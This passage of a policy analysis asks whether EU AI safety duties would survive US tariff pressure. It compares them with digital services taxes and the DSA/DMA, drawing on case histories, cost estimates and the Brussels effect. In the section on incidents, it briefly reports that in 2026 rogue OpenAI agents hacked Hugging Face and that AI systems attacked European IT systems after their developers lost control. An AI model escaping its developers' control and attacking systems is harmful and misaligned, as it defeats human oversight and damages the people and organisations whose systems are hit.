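ITIF also advises Washington to intervene while a law is still a draft. An early version of the EU Space Act placed extra requirements on operators of more than 1,000 satellites, a threshold that mostly affected American companies. In a July 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. LaHood (2025), House members asked Trump to stop the EU from passing the act and similar laws. According to USTR, the EU removed the satellite provisions in December 2025. The timing doesn't prove that American pressure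 caused the change, but the case shows that a threshold can be removed before a law takes effect. Whether the removal corrected a bias or weakened a rule depends on whether very large constellations pose extra risks.

### How far the complaint reaches AI safety rules

USTR lists foreign trade barriers each spring in its National Trade Estimate, which helps set its negotiating priorities. USTR (2026) published the latest edition on March 31. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, welcomed the report's attention to digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localization, local content quotas and payments to news publishers. CCIA did not name AI safety laws. It chose which issues to highlight, so its list is better evidence of the industry's priorities than of everything USTR objects to.

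Critics say the National Trade Estimate covers far more than discrimination. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* calls it "a value judgment" about which public policies the United States supports. St. Louis (2026) argues in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that Trump used tariff threats to push countries into trade agreements that target many of the policies the estimate lists.

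Companies have been asking USTR to pay more attention to AI. In 2024 CCIA complained that EU-US talks had avoided contentious laws, including the AI Act. In October 2026 CCIA (2026) gave USTR a list of 778 digital trade barriers in 76 countries, including "emerging challenges to AI development". A year earlier, CCIA (2025) had counted 516 barriers in 61 countries. Part of the increase comes from the extra countries and three new categories of barrier, and the number per country rose by only about a fifth. The AI complaint CCIA singled out in its 2026 announcement is about copyright rules that limit the use of training data, not duties to prevent serious harm.

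One CCIA complaint seems to concern an AI safety rule. In January 2026, in comments for USTR's annual review of intellectual property protection, CCIA objected to "discriminatory computational thresholds in South Korea", presumably meaning the AI Basic Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. Tax and platform laws use different kinds of thresholds. Most of the digital taxes that USTR investigated in 2020 applied to companies with global revenue above €750 million, according to Crowell's *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*.

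| Rule | Threshold | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most digital services taxes | €750 million in global revenue | Size of the company |
| DMA | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus user numbers | Size and reach of the company |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most powerful models | 10^25 training operations | Computing power used for the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Computing power, then size of the company |

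A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the EU's threshold, wherever its developer was based. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a French model released in 2024, took about twice the threshold.

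Most developers above the threshold will probably still be American. ITIF reports that in 2024 American institutions produced 40 notable AI models, while Chinese institutions produced 15 and European institutions 3. The American share is 69%, close to the 71% of DMA gatekeepers that ITIF counts as American. If that proportion were enough to prove discrimination, almost any rule for advanced AI would count as discriminatory.

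ITIF considers more than the proportion. Japan's law on smartphone platforms applies only to Apple and Google, yet ITIF does not consider it discriminatory, because it addresses a specific competition problem and requires evidence of market power. By the same reasoning, a compute threshold is defensible if models above it pose greater risks. Computing power is an imperfect measure of risk, since better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. But the EU lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also apply the rules to dangerous models below it.

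Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on industry but could strengthen the discrimination complaint. Fewer companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations than with 10^25, so those above the higher threshold are more likely to be American. South Korea chose a threshold ten times as high as the EU's, and CCIA still called it discriminatory.

The objection to large fines applies more easily to AI safety rules. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. ITIF prefers Japan's approach, which bases fines on revenue earned in Japan. The EU could adopt that approach without dropping any testing duties.

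The complaint about forced technology transfer is weaker for AI safety rules, because developers mostly give test results and incident reports to regulators, not competitors. Inspection is more sensitive, because ITIF's *The Administration Is Using Section 301 to Fight Unfair Trade Practices* calls for USTR to investigate laws that force companies to disclose algorithms, and a regulator may need similar access to check a developer's safety claims.

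Foreign governments have a good answer to the charge of discrimination, because California and New York impose similar duties. That answer does not address the cost of the duties, which companies also resist at home. On the day CCIA published its list of foreign barriers, it announced a lawsuit against an Alabama law on app stores.

ITIF says it wants governments to apply their rules evenhandedly, not to stop regulating. An AI testing duty that binds European and American developers alike could meet that standard. The Trump administration's standard is broader. In a February 2025 memorandum that ITIF summarizes, Trump told officials to consider action against foreign regulations that could inhibit the growth or intended operation of American companies. A duty to test a model before release could do that even if it also bound every European developer.

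## The view that AI safety rules will mostly survive trade pressure

The Trump administration may find AI safety rules hard to bargain away even if it is willing to treat any costly foreign rule as a trade barrier. AI companies want European customers, and meeting the safety duties would cost them much less than a digital tax. The largest developers now ask for binding rules, and the accidents of 2026 have given voters a reason to care. Someone who holds this view can expect testing duties to last while accepting that governments sometimes give up digital taxes under pressure.

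### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and following them everywhere is often cheaper than making two versions of its product. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and making separate versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

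The EU, with about 450 million mostly affluent consumers, easily meets the first condition. The effect depends on where the customers are, so an American developer can't avoid the AI Act by training its models in Texas. This answers sceptical members of the European Parliament who, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), point out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. A developer can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that process images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation, but giving up all European sales would cost far more.

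Developers would make a separate version for Europe to meet some rules but not others. A company can easily switch off one feature for European users, so a rule about features may change nothing elsewhere. Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to confine to Europe. A developer that has spent $1 billion training a model won't train a second one to avoid $20 million of European tests, and the results hold for the same model in every country. Security is also hard to confine to Europe, because a thief who copies the model from a server in Ohio has the same model that Europeans use. The developer can still release the model in the United States first and finish the European paperwork later.

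In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU as companies changed the products they sell elsewhere and other governments copied the law. They thought large American companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to change their products, but the AI omnibus has since postponed the duties for those systems. They wrote before the EU added duties for the most powerful models, so their forecast is only indirect evidence about frontier AI.

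The countries that lead in AI have copied the EU's rules less. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023), Canada, Brazil and South Korea modeled their AI bills on the EU's, while the United States, Britain, Israel and Switzerland preferred separate rules for particular uses. Canada's bill then lapsed in January 2025. Draft bills offer little protection against trade pressure. If more countries had similar laws in force, Washington would have to press each of them, and each could point to the others.

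Bradford's argument also assumes that companies decide where to sell. In June 2026 the US government barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that the episode showed how vulnerable Europe, Canada and other countries could be if they lost access to advanced models. A large market protects a rule less well if Washington can stop the supply. But stopping the supply over a testing rule would cost American companies their foreign sales.

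The Brussels effect can even attract trade pressure. An American official who disliked an EU testing requirement could ignore it if it changed only what companies did in Europe, but the more it shapes what developers do in California, the more that official would gain from getting it removed.

### What the duties cost developers

Suppose a company has €10 billion in taxable European revenue. A digital services tax of 3%, a common rate, would take €300 million of that each year. Suppose the company also develops a frontier model, and meeting the AI Act's safety duties requires 100 staff at €400,000 each and €20 million for outside testers. The duties would then cost €60 million, a fifth of the tax. If the company's revenue doubled, the tax would double too, but the testing bill would hardly change. The staffing figures are invented, but the true cost would have to be five times as high to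 match the tax.

Complying with the Digital Markets Act also costs more than the duties in this example, at an estimated $200 million a year for each American gatekeeper. It can also require a gatekeeper to help its rivals, which testing a model and reporting incidents do not. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, but a large developer could face a larger fine for a serious breach of the AI Act.

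The EU duties add even less cost for a company that would do most of the work anyway. California already imposes similar duties, and any developer has its own reasons to protect a valuable model from theft. If the EU dropped its safety duties, such a company would save only the cost of the remaining work. A rule that delayed releases would cost the most, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

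Companies' decisions about the EU's code of practice fit this account fairly well. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and attacked the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show compliance by other means.

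xAI's choice is especially informative, because a company hostile to much of the law accepted the part meant to prevent serious harm. But some companies may have signed only because the Commission had already softened the code, in which case their signatures are partly a result of dilution.

When a safety rule costs companies little, they have less reason to ask their government to threaten tariffs over it. The government can still make the threat because it objects to foreign regulation in principle or wants a concession it can announce.

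### Labs, voters and Congress

By late 2026 the leading American developers were asking for regulatory obligations at least as demanding as Europe's. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation by July. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed over Washington's role (Constantin 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). On September 12 the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

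Anthropic's chief executive then outlined binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the overall pace of progress. He still opposes a pause, but would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation".

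A company that wants Congress to require testing is in a weak position to complain to USTR about a European testing requirement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. That is a reason to be wary of letting the company design the rules, but it matters less for trade, because a company that profits from a rule has even less reason to want it removed.

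But the labs' support has limits. They want a body led by the United States, and might welcome American rules in place of the EU's. Google and Microsoft also sell many other digital services, and their trade associations have many complaints about foreign regulation. An American demand to relax "digital rules" in general could cover AI duties that no AI developer had asked to have removed.

The administration has not adopted the labs' position. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. In September Sacks had said fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington,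 so an appeal from them may not persuade the officials who decide on tariffs.

Sacks argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but developers of the many small custom models that businesses use can't. This supports the claim that the companies with the most influence over trade policy can afford the duties. His argument is a stronger objection to a law covering every model than to the EU's extra safety duties, which start at a threshold few developers reach. VandeHei and Allen note AI safety advocates' reply that small models carry risks too, especially if users can download and modify them.

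The midterm elections of November 2026 produced a Congress more receptive to the labs' proposals. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought the Democrats might have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto, so Trump's signature still matters a great deal. Hashim thinks he might sign, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition.

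It is less clear how much voters cared about AI safety. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two issues, the 56% could include people who were angry about electricity bills but had no opinion on model testing. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

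If Congress required AI safety testing, USTR would find it awkward to call a similar European requirement unreasonable, though Section 301 would still allow it to do so. American companies might also ask foreign regulators to accept U.S. test results, which could reduce duplication without weakening protection if the U.S. tests were as thorough.

Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, see AI safety as one of the most likely areas for transatlantic agreement, but they stress that Trump keeps his main powers over trade and foreign policy. A president who can't pass laws may use tariffs more. They quote Javier Carbonell of the European Policy Centre, who warns that constraints at home "could even encourage greater international activism".

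### Incidents and the push for a global agreement

Visible AI accidents in 2026 weaken the pessimists' argument that governments will concede safety rules because nobody sees the accidents that testing prevents. That year, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Uuk reports that, according to the open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, capable AI systems also attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

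Incidents like these raise B, the rule's political value in the earlier condition for conceding. The hypothetical government whose voters cared little about its AI testing law would keep the law if B rose from €1 billion to more than €2 billion. A minister would struggle to justify weakening incident reporting a month after a widely publicized attack.

Public attention may fade before the next tariff deadline, and opponents can argue that the incidents happened while the AI Act's requirements applied. No government has yet had to choose between a testing requirement and a tariff in a Section 301 case, so the effect on B is still a prediction.

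The incidents have at least changed what European leaders ask for abroad. In autumn 2026 France proposed that the G7 coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about incidents through a new working group. Echikson and Bologa report that the Trump administration blocked the plan. On November 9 France instead published a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In it, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but the declaration imposes no legal duty.

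After the midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement. Uuk, summarizing the Financial Times, writes that the EU hopes a weakened Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies will make a deal easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to work with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She has warned that incidents often cross borders and will probably recur.

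An agreement that included the United States would protect the EU's rules fairly well, because Washington could hardly treat a test it had endorsed as an unfair barrier. But the EU wants American participation, so the administration could use it as further leverage and ask for looser European rules in return for joining. A common standard might also be only as strict as the least willing government will accept.

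Support for global AI rules doesn't guarantee support for strict rules at home. When the European Parliament debated AI governance in October 2026, members broadly favored international cooperation but disagreed about regulation in Europe. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that when lawmakers called for reviving the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI, the Commission defended withdrawing it.

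### Rules that survive only on paper

A government can leave a safety law unchanged and still give the United States much of what it wants by not enforcing the law. Enforcement is also the easiest target for a tariff threat. After the European Commission fined Google in July, Trump called the penalty illegal and threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed it. An official considering a fine on an AI developer now has to expect the same response, and can avoid it by requesting more documents or waiting until the next round of tariff talks ends.

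The AI Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. The people who signed the letter to EU leaders see this as a weakness, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. If a developer reports that its model can't help anyone design a dangerous virus, a regulator without specialists to repeat the test has to take the company's word for it. Relying on self-reporting also complicates the argument about costs, since a duty can be cheap to meet partly because nobody checks the work.

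Several labs test their models for reasons unrelated to European law, which offers some protection. On September 29 the labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

An unenforced law is still worth more than a repealed one. A later Commission could decide on its own to start enforcing the AI Act's testing duties, perhaps after a serious accident, whereas restoring a repealed duty would require a new law. Until enforcement began, developers would know that the Commission could fine them, but they would also have seen that tariffs can discourage it from doing so.

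## Do tariff threats make governments give up digital taxes?

The United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes (DSTs) since 2019, with widely varying results. Canada cancelled its tax two days after a threat. Britain has kept its tax despite more than a year of threats. Poland published a draft of a new one five weeks after President Trump promised a 100% tariff on any country that did so.

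### How a digital services tax works

A country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A search engine or social network can earn a great deal from users in a country where it has few staff and reports little profit. A digital services tax (DST) gets around this by taxing revenue linked to local users. TaxWatch's *Under threat* (2025) counts about 30 countries besides Britain that have introduced one in the past decade. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) counts more than a dozen, probably because people disagree about which levies qualify.

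Suppose a social network sells €5 billion of advertising a year worldwide, and 8% of the users who see it are in France. France treats 8% of the revenue, or €400 million, as French, and its 3% tax comes to €12 million. The company owes this even if it makes no profit. If its profit margin is 20%, it earns €80 million on its French revenue, and the tax takes 15% of that. If its margin is 2%, it earns €8 million, and the tax turns the profit into a loss.

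Britain charges a 2% tax on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The tax applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services and more than £25 million from British users. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), groups can use an alternative calculation that lowers the tax on services with margins below 2.5%. The review also found that some companies had passed part of the cost on to customers, so the tax does not fall only on foreign shareholders.

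American officials object that thresholds like these single out American companies. The Spectator Australia's opinion piece *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) agrees, but it wrongly asserts that every company paying the British tax is American. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports that 32 companies paid it in 2025–26, and that a higher share of them than before came from outside the United States. American companies probably still pay most of the tax.

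Many governments described their DSTs as temporary. For years they have been negotiating new tax rules through the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. One part of these rules, Pillar One, would let countries tax some of the profits of the most profitable multinationals based on where their customers live. Britain has promised to remove its DST once such a system is in place, but the negotiators have never reached a final agreement.

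### France and the truce of 2021

France adopted its 3% digital tax in July 2019, and USTR opened a Section 301 investigation the same month. In December, USTR concluded that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of 100% on up to $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne (VATupdate, 2019). About seven weeks later, Trump and President Emmanuel Macron agreed on a truce in which France postponed that year's payments until December 2020 and the United States held back its tariffs.

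The OECD talks produced no agreement in that time. In July 2020 USTR settled on a smaller penalty, a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of cosmetics, handbags and other goods, and suspended it for six months. France began collecting the tax again in December, and in January 2021 USTR suspended the tariff indefinitely. The first threat delayed collection by some months but did not change the tax.

That month USTR also ruled against the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, with rates from 2% in Britain and India to 7.5% in Turkey. In June 2021 it announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from the six countries and immediately suspended them to leave time for the OECD talks. If imports had stayed the same, the duties would have totaled about $525 million a year, roughly the same scale as the taxes.

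Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain reached a compromise with Washington in October 2021, and India and Turkey accepted similar terms the next month. The European countries could keep their digital taxes until Pillar One took effect. If a company had by then paid more digital tax than it would have owed under Pillar One, it could deduct the difference from later tax bills. In return, the United States dropped the tariffs.

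The countries in the OECD talks also promised not to introduce new DSTs for about two years, and most later extended this standstill to the end of 2024. American pressure may have helped secure the standstill, but the governments with existing taxes gave up little, since they had wanted Pillar One all along.

### India and Canada repeal their taxes

India had a 6% levy on online advertising bought from foreign companies and a 2% levy on foreign e-commerce companies. It abolished the 2% levy in August 2024, more than three years after USTR's ruling and long after the tariff threat had ended. The Indian government cited complaints from businesses that the levy was unclear and hard to comply with, and there is no strong reason to doubt this explanation.

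India's 6% levy ended on April 1, 2025, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. India was seeking a trade deal at the time, so American pressure is a more likely explanation here. Despite the repeal, Trump announced a 26% tariff on India.

Canada passed its 3% digital tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue going back to 2022. Companies had to make their first payment, covering three years, by June 30, 2025. On June 27 Trump broke off trade talks and said he would announce a new tariff on Canada within a week. On June 29 Canada said it would cancel the tax. According to Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025), Prime Minister Mark Carney did so to restart the talks.

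No other case links a threat to a repeal so clearly. Canadian business groups had also opposed the tax, but for years they failed to get it withdrawn. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so L, the loss from a tariff in the earlier condition for conceding, is exceptionally large.

Canada gained little from dropping the tax. Talks resumed, but on August 1 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, officially because of fentanyl smuggling. In October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. Carney may still have feared that keeping the tax would lead to something worse.

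### Britain holds on, so far

In spring 2025 Britain's finance minister, Rachel Reeves, confirmed that the government was considering changes to its digital services tax to avoid American tariffs (City AM). Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) warned that a concession would be unpopular, because the government had just cut welfare and raised taxes on British businesses. It added that a concession could undermine wider attempts to regulate large technology companies.

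The limited trade deal that Britain and the United States announced in May 2025 did not change Britain's digital services tax. The two governments agreed to begin work on a separate digital trade agreement, according to investingLive (2026). Downing Street said the tax "remains unchanged", but a day later Prime Minister Keir Starmer would not guarantee that it would stay that way, according to TaxWatch. When Canada dropped its own digital tax that June, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg Government that Britain had stopped considering changes to its tax some time before.

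Britain's digital services tax raised £944 million in 2025–26, up 17% in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). On the day that figure came out, in April 2026, Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless Britain dropped the tax. The Treasury replied that the tax was fair and proportionate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).

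Trade Representative Jamieson Greer renewed the pressure in August, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. Greer said the threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff" and that Britain was using American companies as "piggy banks". Within days the British government signaled that it was willing to reconsider the tax, according to Ventura (2026) in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. In a letter published by Tax Justice UK, *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaigners then urged Burnham to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. In late October, Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that efforts to reach an agreement on the tax and on online safety rules had stalled.

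The Spectator Australia argues that Britain will probably have to yield, since the tax raises only £944 million and British exports to the United States are worth £200 billion. This comparison overstates the pressure, because the £200 billion appears to include services, which a tariff would not cover, and British exporters could sell some of the affected goods elsewhere. But even a much smaller loss would exceed the revenue from the tax. If a 100% tariff would cost Britain £10 billion a year, for example, a government that cared only about revenue would give up the tax once it thought the tariff more than about 9% likely. Since Britain has kept the tax, its ministers presumably doubt the threat, fear that yielding would invite further demands, or value the tax for reasons besides revenue.

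Trump may have had more influence over a British tax that was never introduced. Burnham had promised to raise property taxes on out-of-town warehouses and use the money to help high-street shops, but the government then ruled the plan out. Allen Simpson, who runs the trade body UKHospitality, told Armstrong (2026), in *Warehouse tax 'dropped over fears of Trump trade war'*, that officials had explained that a tax hitting Amazon would anger the White House. The claim is secondhand and comes from a lobbyist whose members wanted the change, and retail bosses had also opposed the plan, but it is more specific than most such claims.

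### The 100% threat of June 2026

On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override trade deals, including signed ones. As Stan notes, the EU could therefore have lost its 15% tariff ceiling under the Turnberry deal because of a single member state's tax.

Trump did not make clear which countries his 100% tariff threat covered. He wrote that several European countries were close to introducing a digital services tax (DST) and that the tariff would follow "if they proceed". Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* interpreted the threat as applying only to new taxes. But less than two weeks earlier, Trump had threatened France over a tax it had collected for years, and in August Greer extended the 100% threat to Britain's existing tax.

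TaxProf Blog (2026) suggested that the post's real purpose may have been to attract attention. It pointed out that the Turnberry deal had not covered digital services taxes.

Trump would also have struggled to impose the tariff "immediately". He could no longer use emergency powers, Section 122 allows at most 15%, and Section 301 requires an investigation. USTR could build on its earlier findings against France, Britain and others, though it had closed those cases in 2021. But The Spectator Australia notes that Trump had recently imposed 100% tariffs on drones and generic medicines with little warning. Those tariffs covered particular products, so they make a tariff on French wine more believable than one on all French goods.

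In mid-June, Trump said he would have "no choice" but to put a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France scrapped its digital services tax (Tolomia, 2026). Macron answered that France would not bow to pressure (Irish and de La Hamaide, *Macron maintains France will not bend to Trump over digital tax*). Legal Insurrection, a conservative American blog, relayed a claim from Macron's office that the two sides had resolved the matter, but a US official denied this.

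France had been less firm about raising the rate. During the debate on the 2026 budget, the lower house of parliament voted to double the tax to 6%. According to the deputy Laurent Mazaury, in the records of the Assemblée nationale, American officials threatened Section 301 action and the increase then disappeared from the budget. Trade pressure only partly explains this, because the government had opposed the increase from the start. A minister reminded deputies of that opposition and said that a new OECD compromise with the United States allowed talks on Pillar One to resume, according to another record of the Assemblée nationale.

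Poland, by contrast, has kept its plan for a digital tax despite American threats. In March 2025 Trump's choice for ambassador to Warsaw called the tax "not very smart" and predicted that the president would retaliate, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government added the bill to its agenda a year later. When American officials objected again, the finance minister replied that "we are the ones who set taxes in Poland", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Poland Stands By Digital Services Tax Plan, Rebuffing US Threats* (2026).

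Poland published its draft of a 3% digital tax on July 31, 2026, and opened a 60-day consultation, according to KPMG's *Poland* (2026). The tax would apply from January 2027. EY (2026) expected the cabinet to receive the bill later in 2026 but could not give a date. Notes from Poland (2026) points out that President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Trump, might veto it. A veto would stop the tax, as Washington wants, even if no tariff threat had changed the government's mind.

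| Case | Threat | Carried out? | Concession | Time taken | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, 2019–21 | 100% on $2.4 billion of goods, later 25% on $1.3 billion | No, suspended | Payments postponed, tax kept | About seven weeks | Hopes for an OECD deal |
| Six countries, 2021 | 25% on $2.1 billion of goods | No, withdrawn | Taxes kept for the time being, most with later credits | About five months | They already wanted Pillar One |
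| India, 2% levy | The 2021 tariffs | No, withdrawn | Repealed in 2024 | Over three years | Complaints from businesses |
| India, 6% levy | The general tariffs of 2025 | Yes, despite the repeal | Repealed in April 2025 | Weeks | Hopes for a wider trade deal |
| Canada, 2025 | End of trade talks and a new tariff | Talks ended; tariff rose later, officially over fentanyl | Repealed | Two days | Opposition from Canadian business |
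| France, increase to 6% | Section 301 action | No | Increase dropped | Months | The government opposed it |
| France, June 2026 | 100% on wine and champagne | Not by August 2026 | None announced | None | – |
| Britain, 2025–26 | "Big tariff", then 100% | Not by late October 2026 | None, but willing to reconsider | None | – |
| Poland, 2025–26 | Retaliation, then 100% on all goods | No; the tax is not yet law | None | None | – |

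The United States did not put a tariff into effect specifically over a DST in any of these cases, so the threats could be mostly bluff. Canada still gave way before Trump had named a rate.

### What studies of Section 301 found

Nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but older research covers many more disputes. In *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, Bayard and Elliott (1994) reviewed 72 Section 301 cases and judged that the United States had at least partly achieved its aims in 35 of them, or 49%. Governments were more likely to give way if their exporters depended heavily on the American market.

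That figure depends on counting partial successes. By the same standard, France's postponement in 2020 could count as a US success, even though France kept its tax.

Pelc (2010), in *Constraining Coercion?*, analyzed statistics on Section 301 disputes between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments were less likely to concede when they saw a threat as illegitimate. In terms of the earlier condition, such a threat may raise both B, the political value of the rule, and R, the harm from inviting further demands.

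The June 2026 threat looks illegitimate by most standards, since Trump said it would override agreements his own administration had signed. The French and Polish replies fit Pelc's finding, but Canada's response doesn't, because Canada yielded quickly to a threat that followed no formal investigation. Dependence on the American market better explains Canada's response, and it may help explain the response of Britain, which sends only about a sixth of its goods exports to the United States.

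Neither study closely matches the present. The older cases went through formal investigations, while many recent DST threats began as interviews or social media posts. A threat made so quickly may be less credible than one that follows a year of hearings, so success rates from the older cases may overstate how often recent threats work.

### From taxes to safety rules

The United States also chooses whom to threaten. Its success rate will overstate how well pressure would work elsewhere if it picks countries it expects to give in, and understate it if it picks those most determined to keep their taxes. Governments that gave up early also barely appear in the record. New Zealand dropped a bill for a 3% digital services tax in May 2025, saying it preferred an international solution. That may have been the real reason, or it may have wanted to avoid a dispute with Trump.

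A tax also has an obvious minimum value. Britain's finance ministry knows that giving up the DST would cost about £944 million a year, and it will resist the loss, though it knows another tax could raise the same amount. An AI testing rule brings in no revenue, and its value depends on probabilities nobody can measure well. A rule that removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a €100 billion accident is worth €100 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the rule is worth €1 billion a year. A minister who wants to trade the rule away can choose the lower estimate, because there are no tax receipts to check it against.

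This could make safety rules easier to concede than taxes. But a minister can't make up for a lost testing requirement by raising money elsewhere, and an accident after the rule is removed could do far more political damage than a budget gap. We can't tell from the digital services tax cases which of these matters more, because none of them involved a risk to life.

Many DSTs were also bargaining chips, at least in part. A government that introduces a tax to speed up international negotiations, and promises to remove it afterward, is not defeated when it trades the tax for a new system. AI safety rules, by contrast, are usually meant to stay in force. A government might still agree to hold back new AI rules while it negotiates a global agreement, much as the countries in the OECD talks held back new digital taxes for up to three years. Those countries still have no final agreement on Pillar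 One. A similar pause on AI rules could leave new models without new safeguards for just as long.

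## Do platform laws hold out better than taxes? The EU's DSA and DMA

The EU's platform laws have survived American trade pressure better than Canada's and India's digital taxes did. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has pressed Brussels to loosen the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). By early December 2026 the EU had not amended either law in response, and the European Commission had continued to fine American companies. But the Commission held back one large fine at the last minute, reportedly to protect trade talks, and took more than twice as long to decide a DMA case against Google as it took to decide the cases against Apple and Meta.

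The DSA is closer to an AI safety rule than the DMA. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and take steps to reduce them. These platforms must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Under the DMA, which sets competition rules for gatekeepers, fines can reach 10%, or 20% for repeat offenses. The Commission enforces both laws against the largest companies, and it also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

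### Demands and concessions

On February 21, 2025, Trump signed the memorandum that set out the American complaint. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, a brief for the Italian think tank IAI, notes that the memorandum named EU digital regulation as a threat to American commercial interests. It provided a basis for retaliation but contained no request for a particular change from the EU.

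The two sides reached their first deal that July at Trump's golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. The United States also promised to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% once the EU had introduced the necessary legislation. US tariffs on steel and aluminum stayed at 50%.

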